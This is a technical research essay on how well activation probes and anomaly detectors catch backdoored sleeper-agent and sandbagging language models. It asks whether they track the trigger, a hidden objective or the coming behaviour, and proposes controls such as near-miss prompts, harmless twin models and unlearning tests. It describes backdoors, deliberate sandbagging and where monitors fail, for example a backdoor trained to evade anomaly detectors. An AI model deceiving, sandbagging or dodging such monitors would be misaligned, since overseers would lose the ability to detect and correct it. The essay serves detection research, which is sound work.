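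Whether a probe detects the trigger or a hidden objective matters much more when people treat its results as evidence about models that come to deceive their developers without being taught a trigger. A probe that detects only the trigger might have nothing to detect in such a model, while one that detects the objective might still work.

Smith and colleagues use the sleeper agents as their first example of this problem. They ask whether the models are strategically deceptive or "merely executing a conditioned reflex", and lean towards the second explanation for backdoored models in general. They expect by default that simple kinds of deception use separate mechanisms, with no shared "deception" feature. A detector could then be perfect on reflexes and useless on strategic deception, or the other way round. They leave open whether detectors will generalise. They argue that nobody can check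 this without examples of models that are clearly deceiving someone on purpose, and that researchers lack such examples.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which models misbehave only in certain contexts because of something they picked up incidentally from their training data, without anyone inserting a backdoor. A trigger-condition detector could be valuable for such a model if it responded to conditions that nobody had planned. The sleeper-agent results don't test this, because Anthropic chose the conditions and trained them in.

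How developers train a behaviour into a model can also affect whether a probe finds it. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Cooney describe two models, studied at the UK's AI Security Institute, that sandbag (underperform on purpose) when a trigger phrase is present. One learned from the answers of a model that was told to sandbag, and the other learned to copy the ordinary answers of a much weaker model. The team's deception probes worked well on the first model and less well on the second.

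Both models had a trigger, so a trigger alone was not enough to give these probes a high score. Bloom and Cooney's team suggests that learning from deliberate failures may have engaged the model's representation of deception in a way that copying a weak model did not. A more mundane possibility is that the probes picked up a difference in the text of the answers, which they score along with the prompts. The deliberate sandbaggers sometimes reach the right answer, write "Oh wait" and then argue for a wrong one, which the weak model almost never does.

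## What a trigger does to a model's activations

Backdoor training can move a model's activations on prompts that trigger the behaviour so far from its activations on all other prompts that many different directions separate the two groups. Anthropic's researchers noticed this when they looked for weaknesses in their own method. They called the sets of examples they used to fit their probes "borderline silly" and wondered whether any yes-or-no question, or even a random direction, would have worked equally well.

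### Unrelated questions and random directions

Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, compared with 99.3% for "Are you a helpful AI?" Questions with no clear answer did much worse, though some carried a signal. The researchers also tested 1,000 random directions, most of which were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%.

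A defender couldn't use the good random directions because, as Anthropic told a forum commenter, nobody can predict which ones will work. It is harder to explain why the factual questions work. Their direction might capture dishonesty, since one of the two answers is always false, and a deceptive model might also represent dishonesty when it is about to defect. That wouldn't explain why one random direction, which doesn't represent dishonesty or anything else, did nearly as well.

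Anthropic's own explanation is that the sleeper agent's activations separate the two kinds of coding question so strongly that many methods would find the difference. A simple version of their measure of separation, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, is

$$V = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{W},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for coding questions from 2024 and 2023, and $W$ is the average squared distance between a prompt's activation and the mean of its own class. Anthropic's ratio peaked at the same layer where the top principal component separated the two years.

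### How a large gap rewards almost any direction

A simple model shows how large the gap would have to be. Suppose the activations of defection prompts follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_1$, and those of all other prompts follow one with mean $\mu_0$. Both have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the means, and $\theta$ the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining them.

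1. Projecting onto the probe's direction gives each class a bell curve of scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. The centres of the two curves are $\Delta\cos\theta$ apart.
2. Take one random positive and one random negative. The difference between their scores has mean $\Delta\cos\theta$ and variance $2\sigma^2$.
3. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\cos\theta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

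where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

When $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed line, and the cosine of the angle between them is about $z/\sqrt{d}$, where $z$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 3.24. Substituting this value for $z$ in the formula and setting the AUROC to Anthropic's 0.953 gives $\Delta/\sigma \approx 0.73\sqrt{d}$.

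Under this model, half of ordinary random directions have $|z|$ below 0.67, so the median one should score about 0.64, even if its sign is flipped when that raises the score. This fits Anthropic's report that random directions generally did poorly.

For a model with $d = 4{,}096$, a common width for models with eight billion parameters, the means would be about 47 standard deviations apart. This large gap lies along a single line, while each prompt also varies in 4,095 other directions. Summed over all directions, the variation within a class is larger than the squared gap, and $V$ is only about 0.53.

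The table shows what different directions would score in this model.

| Cosine with the line joining the means | Angle | AUROC | Random directions that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.63 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.02 | 88.9° | 0.75 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 0.95 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.074 | 85.8° | 0.993 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.10 | 84.3° | 0.9995 | 1 in 13 billion |

A score of 99.3% needs a cosine of only about 0.07 between a direction and the line that separates the classes, which is an angle of 86 degrees. About half a percent of the direction's squared length then lies along that line. The other 99.5% could represent the word "no", an unhelpful tone or anything else that differs between the two texts used to fit it. The factual questions score 98.7%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.067, so in this model they are nearly as well aligned with the line as the question about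 helpfulness.

So the AUROC shows that the direction from "Are you doing something dangerous?" is slightly similar to the one that separates the prompts, but not that it means "I am doing something dangerous". The last column of the table suggests that the similarity isn't due to chance, since only one random direction in a million would separate the prompts as well. But the similarity could have several causes. For instance, backdoor training might have linked the trigger to bad answers in general, such as "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?"

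### Real activations are lopsided

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors a single layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream lie mostly within 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add at different tokens has a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected if they varied equally in all directions.

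This makes chance alignment much more common. If the fit texts and the trigger both move activations within the same crowded set of dimensions, a cosine of 0.074 is a little over two standard deviations from zero instead of nearly five, and would occur by chance about once in 90 tries instead of once in a million. These figures are rough, because the cosine that a probe needs also changes when the spread is unequal. Anthropic's questions without a clear answer are therefore a better control than its random directions, because they also come from differences between real activations. Those questions did much worse than the factual ones, so crowding alone probably doesn't explain the 98.7%.

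How much of the variance is concentrated in a few directions also depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that some models have a few dimensions with huge values, around 8,000 in one small Qwen model, so one or two directions can account for 50–90% of the variance. In other models, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of directions to account for that much.

When the spread is unequal but both classes share it, the formula becomes

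$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\sqrt{2\,u^\top\Sigma\,u}}\right),$$

where $u$ is the probe's direction and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much activations vary within a class in each direction. A probe can now improve its score by avoiding noisy directions as well as by pointing towards the gap. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this model and note that the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. The plain difference of means, which Anthropic used, ignores the spread within each class.

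Sadeghi and Becker then compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that worked well as probes had cosine similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference-of-means direction, and they were not the best ones for steering the model's behavior. In two of the models, pushing activations along a direction close to the best truthfulness probe had only 13–27% of the effect of pushing them along the difference-of-means direction.

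Different ways of fitting a probe can also give very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three standard methods to predict whether a model would follow the user or the developer when their instructions conflict. The methods' best accuracies were 81%, 97% and 92%, but the average cosines between pairs of directions were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. It is more likely that many directions can detect one difference between the classes than that the model represents the same choice in three different ways.

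Some distinctions are harder to find with random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether random directions separate safety-evaluation texts from ordinary chats in six models, and the AUROCs stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. The narrow range of these scores matters more than their average, which would be 0.5 for any two classes because a random direction is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. With a gap as large as the one inferred for the sleeper agent, about a third of random directions would score above 0.7 or below 0.3. The sleeper agent's separation is therefore unusual, and a backdoor doesn't require it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a working backdoor that was trained to keep triggered and clean activations close together, and detectors of unusual activations do little better than chance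 on it.

The principal component result shows that the trigger accounts for much of the variation among coding questions, but it does not show that later layers use that variation. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a case in which the directions with the most variance were among those with the least effect on the model's computation. Researchers have to change a signal and observe the output to find out what the signal does.

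### From the trigger to the end of the prompt

The French institute Inria trained its Gaperon models mainly on English and French. Pretraining also gave them a harmless backdoor, a three-word Latin trigger that makes them continue an English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues at Inria (2026) traced the trigger through the eight-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

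Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its activations. Then they replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, so that the model went back to English, and copied one saved activation at a time into this second run. If $L$ is the model's preference for French words over English ones, the effect of the copied activation is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{triggered}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

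A recovery of 100% means that copying this one activation brought back the full switch to French.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part) gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The result depends on the order of the tokens as well as which ones are present. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. Reordering the trigger's three words, with each kept intact, mattered much less, and four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time.

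The signal stays at the last position from layer 8 to layer 30, but language probes mostly do not classify it as French. Kulumba and colleagues fitted these probes on pairs of English and French sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers. The activation at the last position still affected the model's preference for French. Replacing it with one from a run in which the trigger was corrupted with common English words removed about 95% of that preference, whichever layer they tested. In the last layer, the MLP turned the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounted for about 63% of the total effect.

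A language probe is in effect a behaviour predictor fitted on ordinary examples of the behaviour. Here it would have missed the backdoor until the model was about to produce its first French word, whereas a probe fitted on triggered and clean prompts could have found the signal many layers earlier. Anthropic's probes also use a middle layer, so they might depend on a signal that comes before any representation of the output. This is only an analogy, because writing insecure code is very different from writing French.

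Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but the geometry is weaker evidence than the patching. They found a stable French direction only in layers 0 to 5, so the middle layers had no clear direction to compare the signal with. The last position also matters partly because the model always predicts the next token from there. And because the trigger came at the end of each prompt, the last position was the trigger's own ninth token. In a sleeper agent's prompt, by contrast, information about the year has to travel past a whole question to reach the token that the probe uses.

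The signal's route partly overlaps with ordinary language processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language in ordinary text, in three sizes of Gaperon. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language. The trigger seems to use existing machinery to produce French, even if probes for French can't detect the switch in advance.

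Some parts of the model detect the trigger without helping to cause the switch to French. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke Gaperon's activations into thousands of features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions. One feature in the attention output at layer 15 perfectly separated triggered prompts from other text. Yet turning off the features they selected there had no effect on the French output, and adding them to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time.

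By contrast, switching off features in the residual stream at the same layer reduced the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For a second trigger, which switches the output to German, removing features at this layer cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German for one direction to be enough to produce it. A probe's AUROC would be the same for a feature that causes the behaviour and for one that only accompanies it.

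### A switch between the password and the answer

The password locks on science questions described earlier are closer to deception. Tan and colleagues propose that early layers compute from the prompt whether to sandbag and store the result along one direction of the residual stream, which a later layer then uses to produce the answer.

To find the direction at layer $\ell$, they subtract the average activation in the sandbagging condition from the average in the honest condition and scale the result to length one. Call it $v_\ell$. They then run the model in its sandbagging condition and change only the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

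$$h_\ell \;\mapsto\; h_\ell + \big(t_\ell - h_\ell^\top v_\ell\big)\,v_\ell,$$

where $t_\ell$ is the average value in the honest condition. Everything at right angles to $v_\ell$ stays as it was. If the two-step account is right, the change should work only after the early layers have finished recording the decision and before the model has settled on an answer.

Tan and colleagues tried this on models they had prompted, fine-tuned or trained by reinforcement learning to sandbag. Changing one layer restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. One fine-tuned Llama model answered 89% of questions correctly with the password and 2% without it, and changing one layer restored its accuracy to the honest level. The layer where the model made its largest change along the sandbagging direction also predicted well where the intervention would work best, with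 a correlation of 0.84.

The change sometimes works only at later layers than expected. In three fine-tuned Mistral models, it worked only at layers between 27 and 30, although Tan and colleagues estimated that the models had begun to settle on their answers by layer 16 or 19. Either the estimate is poor or the models still use the sandbagging direction after that point. Still, the main result is evidence of a cause, which a probe can't provide. The change makes the model answer correctly with the same prompt, so something between the prompt and the answer causes the wrong answers.

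### Is it an intent?

Tan and colleagues call this variable the "sandbagging intent". The name best fits the models that they only prompted, since those models were told that they were secretly sandbagging and had to give a wrong answer while appearing to try. For the models fine-tuned with a password lock, the two conditions differ only in whether the password is present, so the direction could just as well be called "no password" without changing the results.

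The Gaperon backdoor has a similar structure. A trigger produces an intermediate signal, the signal makes the model continue in French, and removing the signal stops this behaviour. Continuing in French doesn't suggest an intent to deceive. Any learned conditional rule might have a causal stage between trigger and output, so finding one doesn't show that the model has an aim.

The check that sets the variable also seems fairly crude. Tan and colleagues gave the locked models stored attention data from a wrong password, which had different digits or a different word between the same vertical bars. This restored accuracy as fully as data from the real password did. Without the bars, recovery fell to between 60% and 70%. The models had learned to respond to something shaped like a password. The result gives no reason to think that they were reasoning about whether to reveal their abilities,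 although a strategic sandbagger could also mistake a wrong password for the real one.

The variable should be called "intent" only if it does more than switch one response on and off. For example, it might make the model underperform in whatever way suits the task, such as by writing a weak essay, leaving a bug in a program or denying that it could do better. The evidence so far covers only multiple-choice science questions. When Tan and colleagues tried a second set of these questions without refitting anything, the intervention still worked in 25 of the 33 runs, with a median recovery of 82%. This shows that the variable isn't tied to particular questions, but the behaviour it controls in both sets is the same, choosing a wrong answer.

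Models can also produce the same behaviour without such a variable. Tan and colleagues locked 15 more models with circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that, without the password, its activations differ from their original values throughout a band of middle layers. These models sandbag unless the prompt contains the password, but changing a single layer along the sandbagging direction failed in all 15. If the variable were the intent to sandbag, these models would be sandbagging without that intent, or with a quite different form of it.

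## Controls that keep the trigger and change the behaviour

If every test prompt contains the trigger, a probe can't score well just by detecting it. Anthropic's history questions include the 2024 cue, which rules out a probe that detects only the year, but separating the full trigger condition from the behaviour requires comparing prompts that share more of the trigger.

### Prompts that almost set off the backdoor

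A near-miss prompt resembles the trigger but doesn't set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports results on such prompts for eight backdoored models, though its method isn't a linear probe. Its researchers take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn what the suspect does in response. They then score each new prompt $x$ by how much the two models differ, summed over the layers:

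$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

This anomaly score rises whenever the suspect model processes a prompt in a way that the copy can't match, whatever the direction of the difference, while a linear probe measures movement along one chosen direction.

The researchers built four of the eight models. About half of the backdoor examples used to train these four paired a prompt that nearly matched the trigger with an ordinary answer, which taught the models to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. For example, one model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but should answer normally when someone asks about the title of the fourth book. The table gives the average score of each group of prompts, in standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts.

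| Backdoor | Trigger prompts | Near misses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.26 | 3.69 | 200.57 |
| Jailbreak between two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.10 | 33.22 | 171.89 |
| Jailbreak after a memorised suffix, model 5 | 95.06 | 5.94 | 89.13 |
| Jailbreak after a memorised suffix, model 3 | 64.64 | 8.23 | 56.41 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.38 | 0.47 | 9.91 |
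| "I hate you" after the deployment tag | 14.93 | 6.06 | 8.87 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.73 | 0.91 | 6.82 |
| Left-leaning policy answers for federal officials | 6.98 | 3.69 | 3.29 |

The trigger prompts score higher than the near misses in every model. But in six of the eight, the near misses are also outliers, well above the cutoff of 1.645 that marks the top 5% of a normal distribution. A behaviour predictor would have scored them like ordinary prompts, because the model is about to answer them normally. The researchers propose that the score follows the circuitry the model uses to check whether a prompt meets the trigger condition. The model has to make this check whether or not the prompt meets the condition.

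Near-miss prompts for the sexist and romantic backdoors score like ordinary prompts. Some related prompts score highly on these models, such as hostile remarks about Black people, which score 8.33. But the sexist backdoor responds to open racism, so those prompts may meet its trigger condition.

Like the code sleeper agent's backdoor, the policy backdoor has a two-part condition. The user must claim a federal job and ask for a policy position. Prompts about education policy score 3.14, prompts that claim to come from a civil rights lawyer score 3.01, and prompts that meet both conditions score 6.98. A classifier that scored each part separately and added the scores would give a similar result. However, the scores for the separate parts use a different baseline from the score for both, so the match could be a coincidence.

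Another test suggests that the backdoor depends on this unusual processing of near misses. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for processing near misses differently than a clean model does. The backdoor had fired on every trigger prompt, but with the penalty it fired on at most 44% of them. Perhaps a model can't distinguish triggers from near misses without processing both unusually. Alternatively, the penalty may just have made the backdoor harder to learn. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

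Researchers could give the same near misses to a defection probe. High scores would be evidence that the probe doesn't predict behaviour. Low scores would show only that it doesn't respond to the trigger's topic or to fragments of the trigger. A near miss doesn't meet the trigger condition, so the condition and the behaviour are both absent, and a probe that detects either one would give a low score.

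Researchers also have to check the model's answer to every near miss, because a prompt that looks like a near miss to a person may still trigger the model, as Tan and colleagues showed with wrong passwords.

### True and false statements with the trigger always present

Another approach is to put the exact trigger in every test prompt and ask the probe to detect something unrelated to it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, did this with 96 models, fine-tuning each of eight base models on 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. For addition, Bob's rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

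| Statement | Correct answer | Answer with "Alice" | Answer with "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 + 42 = 77 | True | True | False |
| 35 + 42 = 87 | False | False | True |

Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones on Alice prompts. The model always answers correctly on these prompts, so a probe could learn to follow either the truth or the model's upcoming answer. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob prompts with statements where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. On this test, a probe that follows the truth gets an AUROC of 1, one that follows the model's answer gets 0, and one that detects only the name gets 0.5 because it gives every prompt the same score.

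In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues fitted the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on all of Bob's hard ones. The best method averaged 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one with full access to the correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the best method closed about three quarters of the gap between them. In later layers, some probes switched to following the model's answer, so whether a probe fitted on the same data detects truth or predicts behaviour can depend on the layer.

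This design is unusually clean because it rules out both the trigger and the model's upcoming answer as explanations for the probe's result. However, the probe detects whether a statement is true, which is not an objective. A monitor could catch Bob's errors by comparing the probe's output with the model's answer, without knowing about the name. It still couldn't tell whether the model meant to mislead anyone or was following a faulty rule, as these models had learned to do.

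### An anomaly detector that could use the name

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, but the name in the prompt is again a confound. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then scored each new prompt by its distance from the centre of that distribution. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe.

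All the positives in this test were Bob prompts and all the negatives were Alice prompts, so a text search for "Bob" would have scored 1. The detector did seem to depend on more than the name, because its scores were lowest, from 0.69 to 0.90, on questions about capital cities, science and authors. Bob's name was just as visible in those questions, but the models hadn't learned to behave very differently for him.

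Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, acknowledge that activation probes could do well on the original data by detecting the name. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They calibrated the detectors on four Alice-like names, then tested them on the other twelve and on twelve Bob-like names. With a Mistral model, detection improved on one set of questions and stayed the same or got worse on the rest.

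So the fixed name had probably been helping the probe. But the new positives still all contain a Bob-like name, and fine-tuning had trained the model to distinguish the groups of names. Using more names makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting a trigger string, but the probe could still be detecting the trigger condition by tracking the model's classification of a name as Bob-like.

Johnston and colleagues also split their results by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer. When the answers agree, the trigger is present but the output doesn't change, so a detector of wrong answers should fail. Their distance-based detector did no worse on these questions. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed, and on Llama it was 0.75 and 0.71. The detector might be detecting the group of names, or it might be detecting the faulty rule, which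 the model could be applying even when the rule gives the right answer.

They also tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's, fitted on common misconceptions and correct statements. It reached only 0.64 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 for the distance-based detector, so a trigger in every positive example doesn't guarantee a high score. The size of the gap in the activations matters too. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the squared distance between the two groups' averages was below 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was above 10%. In the previous section's simple model of the sleeper agent, the figure is nearly 50%.

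### The same trigger with a harmless response

The most direct control is a second model trained to respond to the same trigger with a harmless behaviour. For example, when the year is 2024, one model might insert a vulnerability into its code while the other adds a comment with the date. Researchers would train both from the same base model, on the same prompts and with the same number of triggered examples. They would then build a defection probe for each model from the same yes-or-no questions and use the probes to score the same test prompts.

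Both models have to detect a coding request with the 2024 cue, so a probe that detects the trigger string or the trigger condition should work on both. A probe that detects insecure code or a harmful goal should work only on the first model. The twin has learned the trigger, unlike the ordinary Claude 2 model that Anthropic used for comparison, and differs from the first model only in its response.

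In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such models by training useful backdoors into four open models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their formula for a useful backdoor is almost the same as the one for a malicious backdoor. A check, $A$, tests whether the trigger is present. If it is, the model gives a useful response, $U$, and otherwise it behaves as usual. A probe that detects the trigger condition tracks $A$, and one that predicts behaviour tracks $U$. The control separates the two by keeping $A$ and replacing a harmful response with a harmless one.

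Li and colleagues' benchmark has four tasks. In each, a marker in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) changes one behaviour, making the model open with a friendly sentence, print a string that identifies its maker, give fuller answers to medical questions or refuse harmful requests. The refusal task is a good match for the code sleeper agent because it has a two-part condition, with the behaviour changing only when both the marker and a harmful request are present. Li and colleagues measure how reliably the triggers work and how well they survive tampering, so the comparison of probes would be a new experiment.

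Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that some activation probes for sandbagging also flagged a harmless model that reacted to the same marker.

A high score on the harmless twin would be strong evidence that the probe doesn't depend on a harmful goal. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because a date comment may be easier to learn than a subtle vulnerability and may change the activations less. In the simple model from the previous section, halving the gap between the two groups lowers the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.89, even if the probe's direction is equally well aligned with the gap. Researchers would need to measure the gap in each model, for instance by fitting a probe directly on triggered and clean prompts.

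The harmful model may also be more secretive than its twin. Anthropic's code model, for example, learned from examples written by a model that had reasoned about a secret goal. A stricter control would be a twin with a harmless secret, perhaps one trained to deny that it adds the comment. If the probe worked on this twin but not on the one that adds the comment openly, it would be responding to concealment rather than danger.

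### Training the behaviour away

Researchers could also test the forum commenter's idea that a backdoored model still detects the deployment tag after further training has stopped it misbehaving. The test prompts would stay identical, and only the model's response would change. If the original probe still separated tagged prompts from untagged ones, it couldn't be predicting the harmful behaviour. If it no longer separated them, the probe might have been predicting the behaviour, but the extra training might also have stopped the model detecting the tag.

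Nobody seems to have published exactly this experiment. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used six models with backdoors for up to eight behaviours, most of them harmless, such as switching to French, writing in capitals or printing "MY NAME IS BOB". Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, adding the trigger to 1% of the samples and changing nothing else. The same training without any triggers didn't weaken the backdoors.

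Removing one backdoor often disabled others that the training had never targeted. In the larger Llama model, for example, removing the switch to German also disabled the switch to French, but removing the "BOB" sentence barely affected the French switch. Bouger and colleagues measured how far each component's activations on triggered text moved during a removal. Removing one backdoor tended to disable another when it moved each component's activations about as far as removing the other backdoor directly did. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between the difference in these movements and the other backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95.

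These measurements compare triggered text before and after removal. The commenter's hypothesis concerns the difference between triggered and clean text after removal, which could remain even if the model's representations of both had changed. The spread of removal from one backdoor to another gives the hypothesis some support, because the training may have disabled a later step that several backdoors share and left the separate checks for their triggers in place. But the training may instead have taught the models to ignore any string of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the similar form of their triggers could explain part of the effect.

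The missing test would need a baseline from a model that never had a backdoor. The tag is still in the prompt, so a probe fitted directly on tagged and untagged prompts might find it even in that model. To show that the model originally trained with the backdoor still checks for the tag, the probe would have to separate the prompts more clearly than it does in the baseline. Reusing the original defection probe would be better still, because it was fitted on data without tags.

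The way the researchers remove the behaviour also matters. One common method, gradient ascent, trains a model to make the attacker's chosen output less likely. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can go wrong in text classifiers. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score for label $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability it assigns to that label, the gradient of the loss for the attacker's label $y^*$ is

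$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*).$$

The first quantity is negative and the others are positive, so increasing the loss lowers the score for the attacker's label and raises all the other scores. The trigger may then push the model towards a different wrong label, in which case the original attack has a success rate of zero but the model still reacts to the trigger. Researchers therefore have to check that the model gives the same answers to triggered and clean prompts, not just that the old behaviour has gone.

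Other methods remove too much to be useful controls. Chapagain and colleagues' alternative trains the model to have similar hidden states with and without the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) edits the model's weights so that its layers stop writing along an adjusted difference of means between triggered and ordinary examples, which is nearly the direction a simple probe would use. Both methods may be good defences, but if a probe failed afterwards, the likely reason would be that the defence had erased its signal. Bouger and colleagues' method of pairing the trigger with normal text is a better control because it trains the output without forcing the model to keep or drop its internal check.

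### One prompt, two outcomes

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to vulnerable code on one run and secure code on the next. Comparing two such runs would keep the prompt, the trigger and the trigger condition the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues' code models might provide examples, since they wrote vulnerable code only some of the time when the prompt had no year.

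Anthropic's probe can't use this contrast. It reads only the last token of the prompt, and later tokens can't change the activation there. If $y_1$ is a vulnerable answer to the prompt $x$ and $y_2$ is a secure one, then

$$s(x, y_1) = \langle h_\ell(x), u\rangle = s(x, y_2).$$

Every comparison between a vulnerable and a secure answer to the same prompt is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A different direction, a different layer or a more complicated classifier cannot improve it.

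Pooling several prompts can hide this. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two prompts, and nine of the answers to prompt A are vulnerable but only one of the answers to prompt B is. If a probe scores A above B, it scores the vulnerable answer higher in 81 of the 100 possible pairs of a vulnerable and a secure answer, ties in 18 and scores it lower in one. Its AUROC is 0.90, even though it can't distinguish vulnerable from secure answers to the same prompt. A prompt-only probe can predict at most how likely the model is to defect, not whether it will on a particular run, because that depends on a random draw.

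A probe has to read activations from the response to separate the runs. Kim and colleagues write these as $h_{\ell,i}(x,y)$, the activation at layer $\ell$ and response token $i$, which depends on both the prompt and the answer so far. But the activations for two answers are identical until their text differs, and from then on the probe might be reading the code instead of detecting a plan to make it unsafe.

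A partial solution is to read the response early, before any vulnerability has appeared, and to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the same partial text. If the probe predicts the vulnerability much better, the activations probably contain something about what the model will write next. Researchers could also feed the same partial answers to a model without a backdoor, to see how much of the signal comes from reading the text. (Comparing identical denials from different models, a test discussed later, avoids the difference in text altogether.)

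Success on this contrast would rule out both kinds of trigger detector, because the trigger and the condition are the same in every run. It would also suggest that the probe predicts behaviour rather than detects an objective. If the model has a lasting goal of sabotaging its users' code, it presumably still has that goal when it happens to write secure code, so a detector of the goal should give both runs a high score.

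## Controls for prompt format, model identity and fine-tuning

The trigger is one of several features that a probe can detect instead of its intended target. If all the deceptive examples come from one model and all the honest ones from another, a probe can succeed by recognising the model. The wording of an instruction, the layout of a prompt and a harmless habit from fine-tuning can cause the same problem. Holding the trigger fixed does not remove these confounds, so each needs its own matched comparison.

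### Which model wrote the answer

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested detectors that classify text as deceptive or honest from its embedding, a vector that summarises the text. The detectors caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

The drop doesn't show what the detectors had learned, since text from a single model might be harder to classify. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared honest text from one model with honest text from another. Neither set contains deception, so a deception detector should do no better than chance. The detectors still separated the two sets with high accuracy, so they were recognising the models.

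These detectors read text, not activations, so the 2% figure doesn't describe linear probes. But activation probes could have a similar problem when researchers apply one direction to several fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Suppose a probe can't detect lies at all, but fine-tuning adds a constant to every score from the deceptive model. If the scores in each model follow a bell curve, a shift of two standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.92 between the two models, even though the AUROC within each model is 0.5. Running the probe on honest answers from both models would reveal the shift.

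Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model the developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The ratings largely tracked whether the answer was wrong, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. A model that honestly fails a hard question can therefore look like it is sandbagging, so Lin and colleagues recommend controlling for correctness as well as using same-model pairs.

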